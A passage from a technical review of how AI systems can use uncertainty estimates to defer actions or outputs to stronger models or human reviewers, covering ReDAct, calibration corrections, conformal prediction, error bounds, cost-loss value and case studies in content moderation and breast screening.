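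The first baseline is hard to beat. On GPT-5.2-Codex's coding tasks, a constant forecast of 35% would have had a Brier score of 0.23 (lower is better), while the best of the model's own forecasts from before or after the work scored 0.31. The baselines must use only information available at the time of the forecast. On HotpotQA, adding the final length of the run raised the step-count baseline's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65, but that length is unknown while the agent is still working.

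### Deferring single actions

An agent can defer a single action and then continue, instead of handing over the whole task. The deferral rule needs a separate threshold for each kind of action, because emailing the wrong person, for example, does far more harm than opening the wrong file. Lin and colleagues describe the general rule as comparing the expected result if someone intervenes now with that if the agent continues.

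An agent's confidence in each step may not show when help would be most useful. In the ALFWorld runs, Qwen3.5-9B's first serious mistake came about a third of the way through on average, and the model stated 86% confidence in that action. It later recovered from the mistake in 60% of these runs but completed the task in only 10%, because it had used too many of its 50 steps.

In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) built a system that defers individual actions to a stronger model. A small model proposes each action, and the system calculates the model's uncertainty from the probabilities of the tokens that name the action. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a larger model chooses the action instead. The researchers set the threshold on 100 practice runs so that the large model would take over about five times per run. They then tested the system on 400 ALFWorld runs,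 with Qwen3-80B as the small model and Qwen3-480B as the large one.

| System | Tasks completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 68% | $9 |
| Random deferral | 76% | $14 |
| Deferral by uncertainty | 79% | $15 |
| Expensive model alone | 79% | $52 |

Deferring about 15% of actions was enough to match the expensive model at less than a third of the cost. But random deferral achieved about 70% of the improvement, and its three-point shortfall is within the margin of error. Piatrashyn and colleagues report that uncertainty beat random deferral in every combination of models they tried, which makes it more likely that uncertainty has a real but modest advantage.

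Uncertainty about the action was generally a better signal than uncertainty about the written reasoning before it. On 2,411 steps graded by another model, the AUROCs were 0.68 to 0.71 for the action and 0.60 to 0.68 for the reasoning. The practice runs predict the number of deferrals only imperfectly, because each action by the expensive model changes the situations that the cheap model has to handle next.

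In ALFWorld, most deferrals came late in the run, when the cheap model was already in trouble. This is tolerable when the helper is another model, which can read the whole history in seconds. The agent would interrupt a human reviewer about five times per task, mostly when there is a long history to read and few steps left to recover.

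## Recalibrating the signal and fixing the threshold on held-out cases

Many uncertainty signals give risk estimates that are too high or too low but still rank cases usefully. An operator with labelled cases can correct these estimates without retraining the model. The simplest corrections involve estimating one number and can work with a few dozen cases, while more flexible ones may need hundreds or thousands.

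### Correcting with a single factor

Temperature scaling corrects a confidence c with one number, T:

corrected confidence = σ(logit(c)/T),

where logit(c) = ln(c/(1 − c)) turns a probability into log-odds and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds back into a probability. The operator chooses the T that best fits the outcomes of the labelled cases. If T is 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%, and 90% becomes 75%. Unlike the sampling temperature, T does not affect the answers.

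This correction can't move a confidence across 50%, so it fails for a model that always states more than 50% but is right less than half the time. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* tested 11 models on two multiple-choice tests, using 200 labelled questions from each test for fitting. In eight of the 22 model-test pairs, the best T was at the top of the permitted range, and the remaining ECE was close to the minimum that the 50% barrier allows.

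The barrier disappears if the operator can rescale the probabilities of all possible answers together. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, applied temperature scaling to the answer tokens of Llama-3.1-8B, which solved only 35% of a set of hard arithmetic problems. The ECE fell from 0.62 to 0.09. However, rescaling all the answers together can change the ranking of cases. For example, if a model gives its top answer 60% on two questions, with one rival at 40% on the first and four rivals at 10% each on the second, a temperature of 2 lowers the top answer to 55% on the first question and 38% on the second.

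For an ensemble, the simplest correction is to multiply the spread by a constant, such as 2 if the spread-error ratio is 0.5. A single constant fails when errors grow faster than the spread, as in the river study, where the error was about 2.5 times as large when the spread doubled. Suppose half the cases are easy, with a spread of 1 and a typical error of 2, and half are hard, with a spread of 4 and a typical error of 12.5. The constant that makes the overall ratio 1 is about 3.07, because the hard cases dominate the average. The expected error in the easy cases would then be 3.07 instead of 2, and a rule that defers when the expected error exceeds 3 would send all of them to review. An operator who fitted the constant on easy cases alone would double every spread and expect an error of 8 in the hard cases, well below the typical 12.5.

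A two-parameter correction, a × spread^b, can fit both groups. Here a = 2 and b = 1.32 give the right errors without changing the order of the cases.

In the robot simulator, the factor needed to correct the spread rose from 6.6 after one step to 42 after 368 steps. Singh therefore fitted a separate factor for each forecast length on nine recordings and tested it on the tenth. The share of true values within one standard deviation came within ten percentage points of the expected 68% at every length tested. But after 100 steps, only 84% lay within two standard deviations, instead of the expected 95%, because very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. A deferral rule meant to catch rare, large errors would still be relying on overconfident estimates. For Singh's own models, such factors gave adequate coverage in only 72 of 180 checks on recordings the models had not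 trained on.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling adds an offset to the formula for temperature scaling:

corrected confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b).

The offset b can move a confidence across 50%. In one fit from *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a was 0.25 and b was −0.45, which turns 99.9% into 78%, 90% into 52% and 50% into 39%.

With few labelled cases, the slope a can be badly wrong. One of the fits by Ma and colleagues had a slope of −0.30, which would reverse the ranking. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, fitted Platt scaling to language models that judged whether answers were correct, using 24 labelled cases per fit. They did not allow negative slopes, but a fifth of the fits had a slope below 0.01, which gives almost every case the same probability, as signal Y does.

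Stated confidences of exactly 100% are also a problem, because their log-odds are infinite. The operator has to replace them with a slightly lower number, and the choice affects the recalibrated confidence. With T = 2, 99.9999% becomes 99.9%, but 99% becomes 91%.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. It merges confidence levels into groups, using the procedure that Dimitriadis and colleagues apply to reliability diagrams, and replaces each confidence with its group's success rate. It can fit a rising curve of any shape, but a small group may get a probability of 0% or 100% by luck. It also gives different confidence levels the same value, which leaves the operator fewer thresholds to choose from. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, isotonic regression reduced about 20 distinct confidence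 levels to five on average, and sometimes to one.

The table compares the ECE of stated confidence before and after each correction. The results for ARC (school science questions) and TruthfulQA are from that study. The results for PopQA (factual questions) and MMLU are from Zhao and colleagues, who fitted each correction on half of the cases and tested it on the rest.

| Model and test | Uncorrected | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
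|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Llama3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 0.425 | 0.089 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Llama3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
| Llama3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 |

Platt scaling did well throughout. On PopQA, it had a lower ECE than the interventions inside the network that Zhao and colleagues designed for the same purpose.

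The number of labelled cases needed also depends on how often the model makes confident errors. Ma and colleagues found that just 50 cases improved calibration substantially, and that hard problems required fewer cases than easy ones. A small sample of easy problems may contain hardly any confident errors to estimate the correction from.

### What these corrections leave unchanged

A strictly increasing map g keeps cases in the same order of confidence, because g(c₁) > g(c₂) exactly when c₁ > c₂. AUROC depends only on that order, so it stays the same. The risk-coverage curve doesn't change either, because any threshold on the corrected confidence accepts the same cases as some threshold on the original.

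For Llama3.2-3B on TruthfulQA, Platt scaling cut ECE from 0.425 to 0.036, but AUROC remained 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. An operator can learn from the corrected probabilities that the model is wrong more than half the time, but not which answers to review.

In *UCCI*, Kotte (2026) used isotonic regression to decide which photo-search queries a small language model should pass to a larger one. Kotte fitted the regression on 30% of 75,000 labelled queries, chose the threshold on another 20% and tested the result on the remaining 50%. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE from 0.12 to 0.03, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.08. Passing on only the uncertain queries cost 31% less than always using the larger model and was slightly less accurate. Kotte attributes most of the benefit to calibration, not threshold tuning. But isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases,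 so a well-chosen threshold on the original signal would have passed on the same queries. Calibration makes the threshold easier to calculate from costs and to explain.

A correction that varies with the type of case can improve the ranking. In the earlier loan example, separate corrections would raise the stated 80% to 95% for salaried applicants and lower it to 65% for self-employed ones, so a threshold of 75% would defer only the self-employed applicants' cases. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) does this for suggested code changes by applying Platt scaling locally to clusters of similar cases. But each group needs enough labelled cases of its own.

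### Conformal prediction

None of these corrections guarantees anything about new cases. Conformal prediction does, even if the original signal is poor. For a system that gives 90% intervals, the operator

1. sets aside n labelled cases that played no part in training or earlier corrections;
2. calculates a score for each, max(L − y, y − U), where L and U are the ends of the interval and y is the truth, so that the score is positive if the interval misses;
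3. sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position 0.90 × (n + 1), rounded up;
4. extends both ends of every new interval by that score.

With 99 cases, the position is 90. If the 90th score is 1.5, an interval from 8 to 12 becomes 6.5 to 13.5. As with the rank histogram, if the old and new cases are exchangeable, the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is no higher than the 90th score at least 90% of the time.

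This 90% is an average over new cases and over all the samples of 99 cases the operator might have drawn. The coverage from one such sample has a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Coverage can differ much more between subgroups. If a fifth of the cases are unfamiliar, intervals that contain the truth for 95% of familiar cases and 70% of unfamiliar ones still have 90% coverage overall.

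*LLMs are Overconfident* applied the method to the FermiEval estimates. Coverage of the 99% intervals rose from about 65% to about 99%. For GPT-4o mini, the interval score, which penalizes both width and misses, improved from 238 to 109. But the method adds the same amount to every interval, so it doesn't change their order by width, and width is no better a guide than before to which answers need review.

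For questions with a fixed list of options, conformal prediction produces a set of answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), several language models debate a question, and the system acts if the set contains a single answer and otherwise escalates to a person. With a target rate of 95%, the set contained more than one answer in 81.9% of the cases where the models had agreed on a wrong answer, so the system would have sent these errors to a person.

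Even with 95% coverage, more than 5% of accepted answers can be wrong. If 1,000 questions produce 500 single-answer sets and all 50 misses fall among them, 10% of the accepted answers are wrong. In the debate experiments, accuracy was 90.0% to 96.8% on questions where the system reached a single answer before the last round. Stopping as soon as one answer remains also invalidates the coverage guarantee, which applies only to a round fixed in advance.

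### A limit on errors among accepted cases

To limit errors among accepted cases directly, the operator can fix a threshold, grade a random sample of the cases it accepts, and calculate a one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound on their error rate. The threshold passes if the bound is below the maximum acceptable error rate.

Suppose the limit on the error rate is 5%, the confidence level is 95%, and the sample contains 200 accepted cases. Four errors give an upper bound of about 4.5%, so the threshold passes. Five errors give about 5.2%, so it fails, although the observed error rate is 2.5%. If the true error rate were exactly 5%, four or fewer errors would occur in 2.6% of samples and five or fewer in 6.2%, which is more than the 5% chance of passing that the confidence level allows.

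A threshold whose true error rate is above the limit is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of passing. This guarantee assumes that the held-out cases are independent and come from the same source as the cases the system will handle. It applies to the average error rate across those future cases, not to the risk in any single case or subgroup.

Operators usually want to try several thresholds, which makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of this error by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds, each must pass at a confidence level of 99.5%.

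| Errors in 200 accepted cases | Upper bound, one threshold | Upper bound, ten thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 4.5% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 6.9% |

A sample with four errors no longer passes, since the maximum is now two. Alternatively, the operator can list the thresholds in advance, test them in that order at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. This needs no correction, but starting with the strictest threshold is risky because it may accept too few cases to pass the test.

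*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* tested each distinct confidence level as a threshold, with a Bonferroni correction. At a 20% error limit, only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had a threshold that passed. The table shows how these three did on new questions.

| Model and test | Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers |
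|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

With an error limit of 10%, no combination passed, even though Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on only 8.2% of the ARC questions. Even a single threshold chosen in advance would have needed 12 or fewer errors on 200 labelled questions (6%) to pass.

Before labelling anything for such a test, an operator can check whether the limit is practical. If the overall error rate is μ and the limit is α, the system must defer at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all cases, even with a perfect ranking. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives an example from recognizing names in text. To meet a 10% limit, a large model with a 24% error rate must defer at least 15.6% of cases, and a smaller model with a 42% error rate must defer at least 35.6%.

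Some methods accept more cases by giving a weaker guarantee. They limit the expected number of accepted errors divided by the expected number of accepted cases, averaged over the samples used to set the threshold. The threshold from one sample may therefore allow too many errors if thresholds from other samples allow fewer. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that the standard theorem for conformal risk control does not cover this ratio, because the theorem requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. A stricter threshold usually lowers the error rate among accepted cases, but it can also raise it by removing correct answers.

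In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) construct an example in which a published rule exceeds even this average limit. The rule takes the loosest threshold that looks good enough on the sample, which favours thresholds that had few errors there by chance. Their replacement starts from a safe threshold, certified on separate data, and loosens it by only a few cases. Suppose the limit is 5% and the safe threshold accepts 40% of cases with a 2% error rate. With 1,000 labelled cases, their formula allows the new threshold to accept at most ten more cases than the safe one.

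### Thresholds for agents

Lin and colleagues point out that guarantees of this kind are hard to keep for individual steps of an agent's run, because each decision changes the situations that follow. An operator can avoid this problem by treating each complete run as one case.

*Think Short, Defer Smart* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) sets two thresholds for a small model that can defer single actions to a larger one. One determines when the small model stops reasoning, and the other determines when it defers. For each of 20 to 45 pairs of thresholds, the paper tests whether the agent's success rate is high enough and whether it defers at most 70% of its steps. A pair must pass both tests after a Bonferroni correction. If runs are independent and of the same kind, the chosen pair meets both limits with at least 90% probability.

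On programming problems, questions that required several searches, and simulated household tasks, the chosen pairs met both limits on average in new runs. The required success rates were modest, at 69%, 22% and 52%. If no pair passes, the small model works alone, which keeps deferrals within budget but does not ensure the required success rate. A system that defers to people because errors are serious should instead send them every case when no threshold passes.

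### What happens when the cases change

Distribution shift affects the methods differently.

| Method | What it guarantees without a shift | After a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, Platt and isotonic corrections | Nothing about new cases | The corrected probabilities can be worse than the original ones |
| Conformal intervals or answer sets | Average coverage | The guarantee no longer holds |
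| Upper bound on errors among accepted cases | An error rate below the limit, with 95% confidence | The guarantee no longer holds |
| Continuously updated intervals | Long-run coverage | The guarantee still holds, but many misses can occur just after the change |

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* reports that thresholds chosen on ARC for a 20% limit led all five models tested to exceed that limit on TruthfulQA, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Fitting a new temperature for TruthfulQA reduced the excess from 12.6 to 0.9 points for Gemma3-12B. For Llama3.1-8B, the excess stayed near 30 points because the model's confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

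A correction can also transfer from easy problems to hard ones but not the reverse. Ma and colleagues fitted an isotonic map for a Llama model on easy mathematics problems, and it lowered the ECE on hard ones by 0.21. But a map fitted on the hard problems raised the ECE on the easy ones by 0.19.

After each observation, Asch and colleagues adjusted the amount added to both ends of later forecast intervals for three AI weather models. For a 90% interval, a miss increases this amount by 0.9η and a success reduces it by 0.1η, where η is a chosen step size, so nine successes balance one miss. After T forecasts, the miss rate differs from 10% by the total change in the added amount divided by ηT. This difference shrinks over time if the amount stays bounded, whether or not the weather changes.

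Before recalibration, average coverage was mostly below the 90% target. It came within one percentage point of the target in days and within a tenth of a point after about a month, while the CRPS hardly changed. The guarantee does not extend to extreme weather, where coverage improved for temperature but only marginally for rainfall. The method also needs the outcome of every forecast. Weather observations supply these outcomes, but an operator who accepts AI outputs without review would have to rely on random audits.

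Unlabelled cases cannot replace those outcomes. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two possible new tasks that look identical without labels, but the AI is right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any probability the operator assigns will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

They also tested 448 transfers of corrections between tasks. Platt scaling fitted on the old task made the Brier score worse than no correction in 34% of transfers, compared with 13% for temperature scaling fitted on the old task and 9% for temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labelled cases from the new task. The 16-case correction lowered the average Brier score from 0.41 to 0.24. Stating 50% for every answer would have scored 0.25, so most of the gain came from removing false confidence. Sixteen labels can therefore correct the worst overconfidence on a new task, but certifying a 5% limit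 on errors still takes at least 59 accepted cases from that task.

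## Measuring what deferral gains when human reviewers also err

A limit on the error rate among accepted cases covers only the outputs that nobody reviews. The operator also pays for every review, and reviewers get some of the deferred cases wrong. To judge whether deferral is worthwhile, the operator has to compare its total cost with the cost of operating without the uncertainty estimates.

Weather forecasters make this comparison with a measure called relative value. It rests on the cost-loss model, in which a user can pay a cost C to protect against a bad event, such as ice on a road, and otherwise loses L if the event happens. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to Ångström in 1922. Price and colleagues credit relative value to papers by Richardson and Wilks from 2000 onwards, though ECMWF had issued a memorandum on the subject, *Skill and relative economic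 value of the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, in 1998.

For deferral, the bad event is an AI error and the protection is a human review. An operator without a signal can defer every case or none, and would choose the cheaper of these two fixed policies. The relative value of a deferral rule is then

(cost of the better fixed policy − cost of the rule) / (cost of the better fixed policy − cost with a perfect signal).

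The value is 1 for a perfect signal and 0 for a rule that saves nothing. If it is negative, ECMWF's *Decisions decisions* advises the user to go back to the fixed policy.

Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. The rule defers 200 cases, including 60 of the errors. A review costs 1, an error costs 4, and reviewers are always right. Deferring nothing costs 400 and deferring everything costs 1,000. The rule costs 200 for the reviews and 160 for the 40 errors it misses, or 360 in total. A perfect signal would send only the 100 errors to review, at a cost of 100. The relative value is (400 − 360)/(400 − 100), or 0.13.

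If an error costs 10, both fixed policies cost 1,000, the rule costs 600, and the rule's value rises to 0.44. Richardson shows that the value always peaks where C/L equals the base rate of the event, here 10%. The peak value equals the share of errors that the rule defers minus the share of correct outputs that it defers, or 0.60 − 0.16 in this example. The rule has a positive value only if an error costs between 3.3 and 20 times as much as a review. Deferring nothing is cheaper if errors cost less than that, and deferring everything is cheaper if they cost more.

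Operators benefit over a wider range of cost-loss ratios (C/L) when they can adjust the threshold. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, a single yes/no forecast for the next day had value only for users with a C/L between about 0.06 and 0.56. An ensemble's probabilities, which let each user choose a threshold, had value between 0.01 and 0.89.

Summary scores can hide these differences between users. The Brier skill score measures the improvement in Brier score over always forecasting the base rate. Richardson notes that it equals the overall value to users whose C/L is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For half of these imaginary users, the loss from an error is less than twice the cost of a review. Richardson cites much lower ratios for real users, such as 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. An operator should therefore compare signals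 at its own C/L.

### Net benefit in medicine

Doctors have an equivalent measure for deciding whom to treat. They treat patients whose probability of disease is above a threshold t. A threshold of 5% implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, as *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, give the formula

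net benefit = TP/n − (t/(1 − t)) × FP/n,

where TP is the number of treated patients who have the disease, FP the number of treated patients who don't, and n the number of all patients. Researchers plot it against t and compare it with treating everyone and treating no one.

In the example with an error cost of 4, deferral takes the place of treatment and t is C/L, or 0.25. The net benefit is 60/1,000 − (1/3) × 140/1,000 = 0.013, which is equivalent to catching 13 errors per 1,000 cases with no needless reviews. Dividing the net benefit by the 10% error rate gives 0.13, the same relative value as before. Medical statisticians call this ratio relative utility, and it is the subject of *Using relative utility curves to evaluate risk prediction* (2009). *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* gives a second formula for cases where treating everyone is the better default.

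Millard and colleagues also suggest plotting the highest net benefit that recalibration could achieve. The gap between that curve and the actual one is the net benefit lost to miscalibrated probabilities, which an operator can recover without a new signal.

According to Laugesen (2023), relative value covers only yes/no decisions and assumes that users care only about their average cost. A more serious limitation for deferral is that the cost-loss model assumes protection always works.

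### When reviewers make mistakes

Suppose reviewers err on 10% of the cases they receive. The 200 deferred cases then contain 20 errors after review, which add 80 to the cost and bring the total to 440, so the operator would do better to defer nothing. A perfect signal with the same reviewers would cost 140, so the relative value is −0.15.

Deferral uses 200 reviews to replace 60 AI errors with 20 human ones, which removes 40 errors, or one for every five reviews. It is worthwhile only if an error costs more than five reviews. If an error costs as much as 10 reviews, deferral is worthwhile again, because the rule's total cost equals that of 800 reviews, compared with 1,000 for deferring nothing.

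The table adds two simple alternatives. One reviews 200 cases chosen at random. The other chooses cases by a basic feature, for example the 200 longest documents, and is assumed to catch 50 errors.

| Policy | Perfect reviewers, error cost 4 | Reviewers err on 10%, error cost 4 | Reviewers err on 10%, error cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer nothing | 400 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Defer everything | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
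| Defer 200 at random | 520 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Defer the 200 longest | 400 | 480 | 900 |
| Defer 200 by the uncertainty signal | 360 | 440 | 800 |
| Perfect signal | 100 | 140 | 200 |

Random review looks bad here because the reviewers err as often as the AI does overall, so on balance they remove no errors. In the last column, using the uncertainty signal saves 200 compared with deferring nothing, but using document length alone saves half of that. The signal's added benefit is therefore only the other 100, minus the cost of computing it. Simple alternatives have also done well in real tests. In the river study, predicted flow ranked errors almost as well as ensemble spread did, and in ReDAct, random deferral achieved about 70% of the improvement.

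Reviewers may also become less accurate as their workload grows. Suppose an error costs 10, reviewers err on 5% of cases, and the rule defers 200 cases at a total cost of 700. Deferring 300 cases would send reviewers 20 more AI errors and lower the cost to 650. But if the extra work raised their error rate to 8% on all 300 cases, the cost would rise to 740. An operator can check for this by mixing cases with known answers into the queue and comparing reviewers' accuracy on busy and quiet days, and early and late in a shift.

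### Content moderation

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied language models that check online posts against moderation rules. They estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of an error from the customers a company would lose. By these estimates, a review costs about 64% as much as an error.

Bachar and colleagues trained a small model to predict a language model's errors from its token probabilities, its stated confidence and two special answers it could give instead of yes or no. One meant that the evidence was insufficient, and the other that the policy did not cover the case. They suggest sending cases with insufficient evidence to senior reviewers and using the policy gaps to improve the rules, since an unclear rule is hard for human reviewers to apply too.

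The table shows results for GPT-4o mini on about 900 test cases, 135 of which it got wrong. The formula behind the reported costs subtracts the cost of every error that reviewers catch, even though that cost was never included in the total. The last column omits this subtraction, and its values are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures.

| Policy | Cases deferred | Reported cost | Corrected cost |
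|---|---|---|---|
| Defer nothing | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Probability of the top answer | 339 | $138 | $235 |
| Gap between the top two probabilities | 331 | $132 | $229 |
| Learned combination | 148 | $38 | $127 |

When a review costs 64% as much as an error, deferral reduces total cost only if more than 64% of the deferred outputs are wrong. About 31% were wrong when deferral was based on the gap between the top two probabilities, and about 64% when it was based on the learned combination. The combination therefore only breaks even, instead of saving 70%, and only if reviewers never err. Bachar and colleagues also removed many correct outputs to balance the data, so a larger share of reviews would probably be unnecessary in live use, where errors are rarer.

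The learned combination is still a much better signal. It caught about 95 errors with 148 reviews, while the gap between probabilities caught about 103 with 331. If catching an error were worth four reviews, the same decisions would have a relative value of about 0.57 for the combination and 0.20 for the gap.

### Breast screening

Radiologists normally read every breast screening exam, which amounts to deferring every case, so the Dutch test of deferral has to show a saving over that policy. In the half of the data used for testing, the AI handled about 7,900 exams alone and missed one cancer that radiologists had found. On those figures, the scheme is worthwhile if avoiding about 7,900 double readings outweighs missing one cancer. But one observed miss is compatible with an expected number as high as 5.6, in which case the scheme would avoid only about 1,400 double readings per missed cancer.

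Radiologists also miss cancers. According to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, the full dataset included 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal result and the next screening. Double reading therefore missed up to 9% of the 366 cancers, though some interval cancers are not yet visible at the exam.

The test used past exams, which radiologists had read in ordinary sessions with easy and hard ones mixed. If an AI removes the easy exams, radiologists will read a harder series with more cancers in it, and their accuracy could rise or fall. Their reading time may also fall by a smaller percentage than the number of exams. If uncertain exams take 50% longer than the others, removing 38% of exams saves only 29% of the time. RSNA describes the effect on reading time as a question for a prospective trial.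 Verboom, the study's lead author, told AJMC (2025) that the numbers would differ in countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each exam.

The best uncertainty measure in the study was fairly simple. Healthcare in Europe, a medical news site, describes it as the entropy of the mean malignancy probability for the most suspicious region. Entropy depends only on that mean and is highest at 50%, so the rule defers exams in a middle band of probabilities. Comparing it with the same kind of band on a single malignancy score would show whether the averaging helps. Dividing exams between the AI and human readers this way seems sensible, since HealthManagement's *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that the AI came close to double reading on the exams with low uncertainty.

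*TRUST* (2026) summarizes MASAI, a randomized trial with working radiologists. AI-supported triage reduced the screen-reading workload by 44% without lowering the cancer detection rate, and a follow-up found that interval cancers were not meaningfully more common than with double reading. The trial shows that radiologists can maintain their results when AI changes their workload, but it did not test the Dutch uncertainty rule.

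Some programmes may soon go further and let AI report clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. In September 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the Berlin company Vara had EU clearance for an AI that does this.

### How the AI's answer and confidence affect reviewers

An operator also has to decide whether to show reviewers the AI's answer. In the running example, 60 of the 200 deferred outputs are wrong, and reviewers working alone make 20 errors. Suppose reviewers who see the answer make only 3 errors on the 140 cases where the AI is right. If they also accept 12 of the 60 wrong answers, they make 15 errors in total, so showing the answer helps. If they accept 24, they make 27 errors, so showing it hurts. Showing the answer is riskier on deferred cases than on others because the AI is wrong more often on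 them.

*A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports a reader study in which six radiologists assessed mammograms with and without AI assistance. With assistance, the accuracy score, averaged over assessment categories, rose from 51.1% to 55.0% for senior radiologists and from 46.1% to 56.4% for mid-level ones. Both groups then scored higher than the AI alone (52.9%), so they did more than copy it. The seniors' average reading time fell from 52 to 24 seconds. An operator would need the same figures for only the exams where the AI is uncertain. On those exams, faster reading could mean that radiologists check the AI's answer less carefully.

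Effects in routine work may be smaller. In the prospective study in *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025), radiologists saw a green or grey box for each breast. Two of the eight radiologists recalled significantly fewer women after the AI was introduced (p = 0.02 and p = 0.01). Neither result would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight radiologists, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

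Strong and colleagues tested people on the kind of uncertain case that an AI would defer to them. They gave 20 biomedical researchers, who were not specialists in the field, the reports for the 30 most uncertain of an AI's 540 predictions about spinal disorders. Participants answered first, and if they disagreed with the AI, they saw its prediction with reasons for and against it and could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better with this guidance than the AI did alone. Whether they changed their answers also depended on whether the AI was right, so they did not simply give in to it.

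The design is worth copying because it prevented the AI from influencing the first answer. But participants who agreed with the AI went straight to the next case, so the procedure could not correct errors they shared with the AI. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without guidance, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

Showing reviewers better-calibrated confidence does not reliably help them. Nalisnick and colleagues describe experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people tended to do better when the displayed confidence was deliberately too high or too low. Cao and colleagues found that displaying confidence helped, but calibrating it made no difference. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, improving the AI made the human-AI team perform worse.

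Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez trace this to the earlier problem, in which the doctor knows more than the AI about patients with identical scans. If the AI gives two such patients 70%, but the doctor's extra knowledge makes the true probabilities 90% and 50%, the 70% is calibrated, yet the doctor can't tell from it how far to adjust for either patient. They propose calibrating the AI separately at each level of the human's confidence. A deferral system can handle the two uses separately, applying the threshold to a calibrated probability and showing reviewers whatever display works best for them.

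### Whether uncertainty research neglects people

Devic and colleagues argue that researchers who study the uncertainty of language models neglect the purpose of that work, which is to help people decide when to trust an answer. Researchers mostly compete on measures such as ECE and the Brier score, and rarely test whether people make better decisions. Devic and colleagues judged 22 common benchmarks by whether they relate to a real task, have realistic inputs, require effort from people and involve harm if a decision is bad. Only two benchmarks, both built from real Google searches, met the first three criteria, and none met the fourth. They call for trials that compare three groups, one given AI advice and uncertainty estimates, one given only the advice and one given no advice.

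Devic and colleagues argue against postponing human studies until the technical groundwork is done. They point to explainable AI, where researchers developed explanations for years before finding that these sometimes made people's decisions worse. They also reject the objection that human studies are too slow and expensive, arguing that a failed deployment costs more. They cite a sepsis warning tool from the software company Epic that performed poorly in hospitals and lost the trust of clinicians and nurses.

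A third reply, which Devic and colleagues partly concede, is that better ranking and calibration can be useful even if people do not change how they respond to uncertainty. When code applies the deferral threshold, ranking and calibration determine which cases reach a person, even if that person never sees a confidence figure. But they do not determine how many deferred cases the reviewers get right, and in the running example a reviewer error rate of 10% was enough to turn a saving into a loss.

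The objection about cost is also weaker for deferral, because the operator needs to measure reviewers only on the cases the rule would send them. If reviewers made 20 errors in a graded sample of 200 such cases, the 95% Wilson interval for their error rate would be 7% to 15%. The rule in the example breaks even at a reviewer error rate of 5% on deferred cases when the error cost is 4, and at 20% when it is 10. This sample would therefore be enough to reject the rule at an error cost of 4 and accept it at 10.
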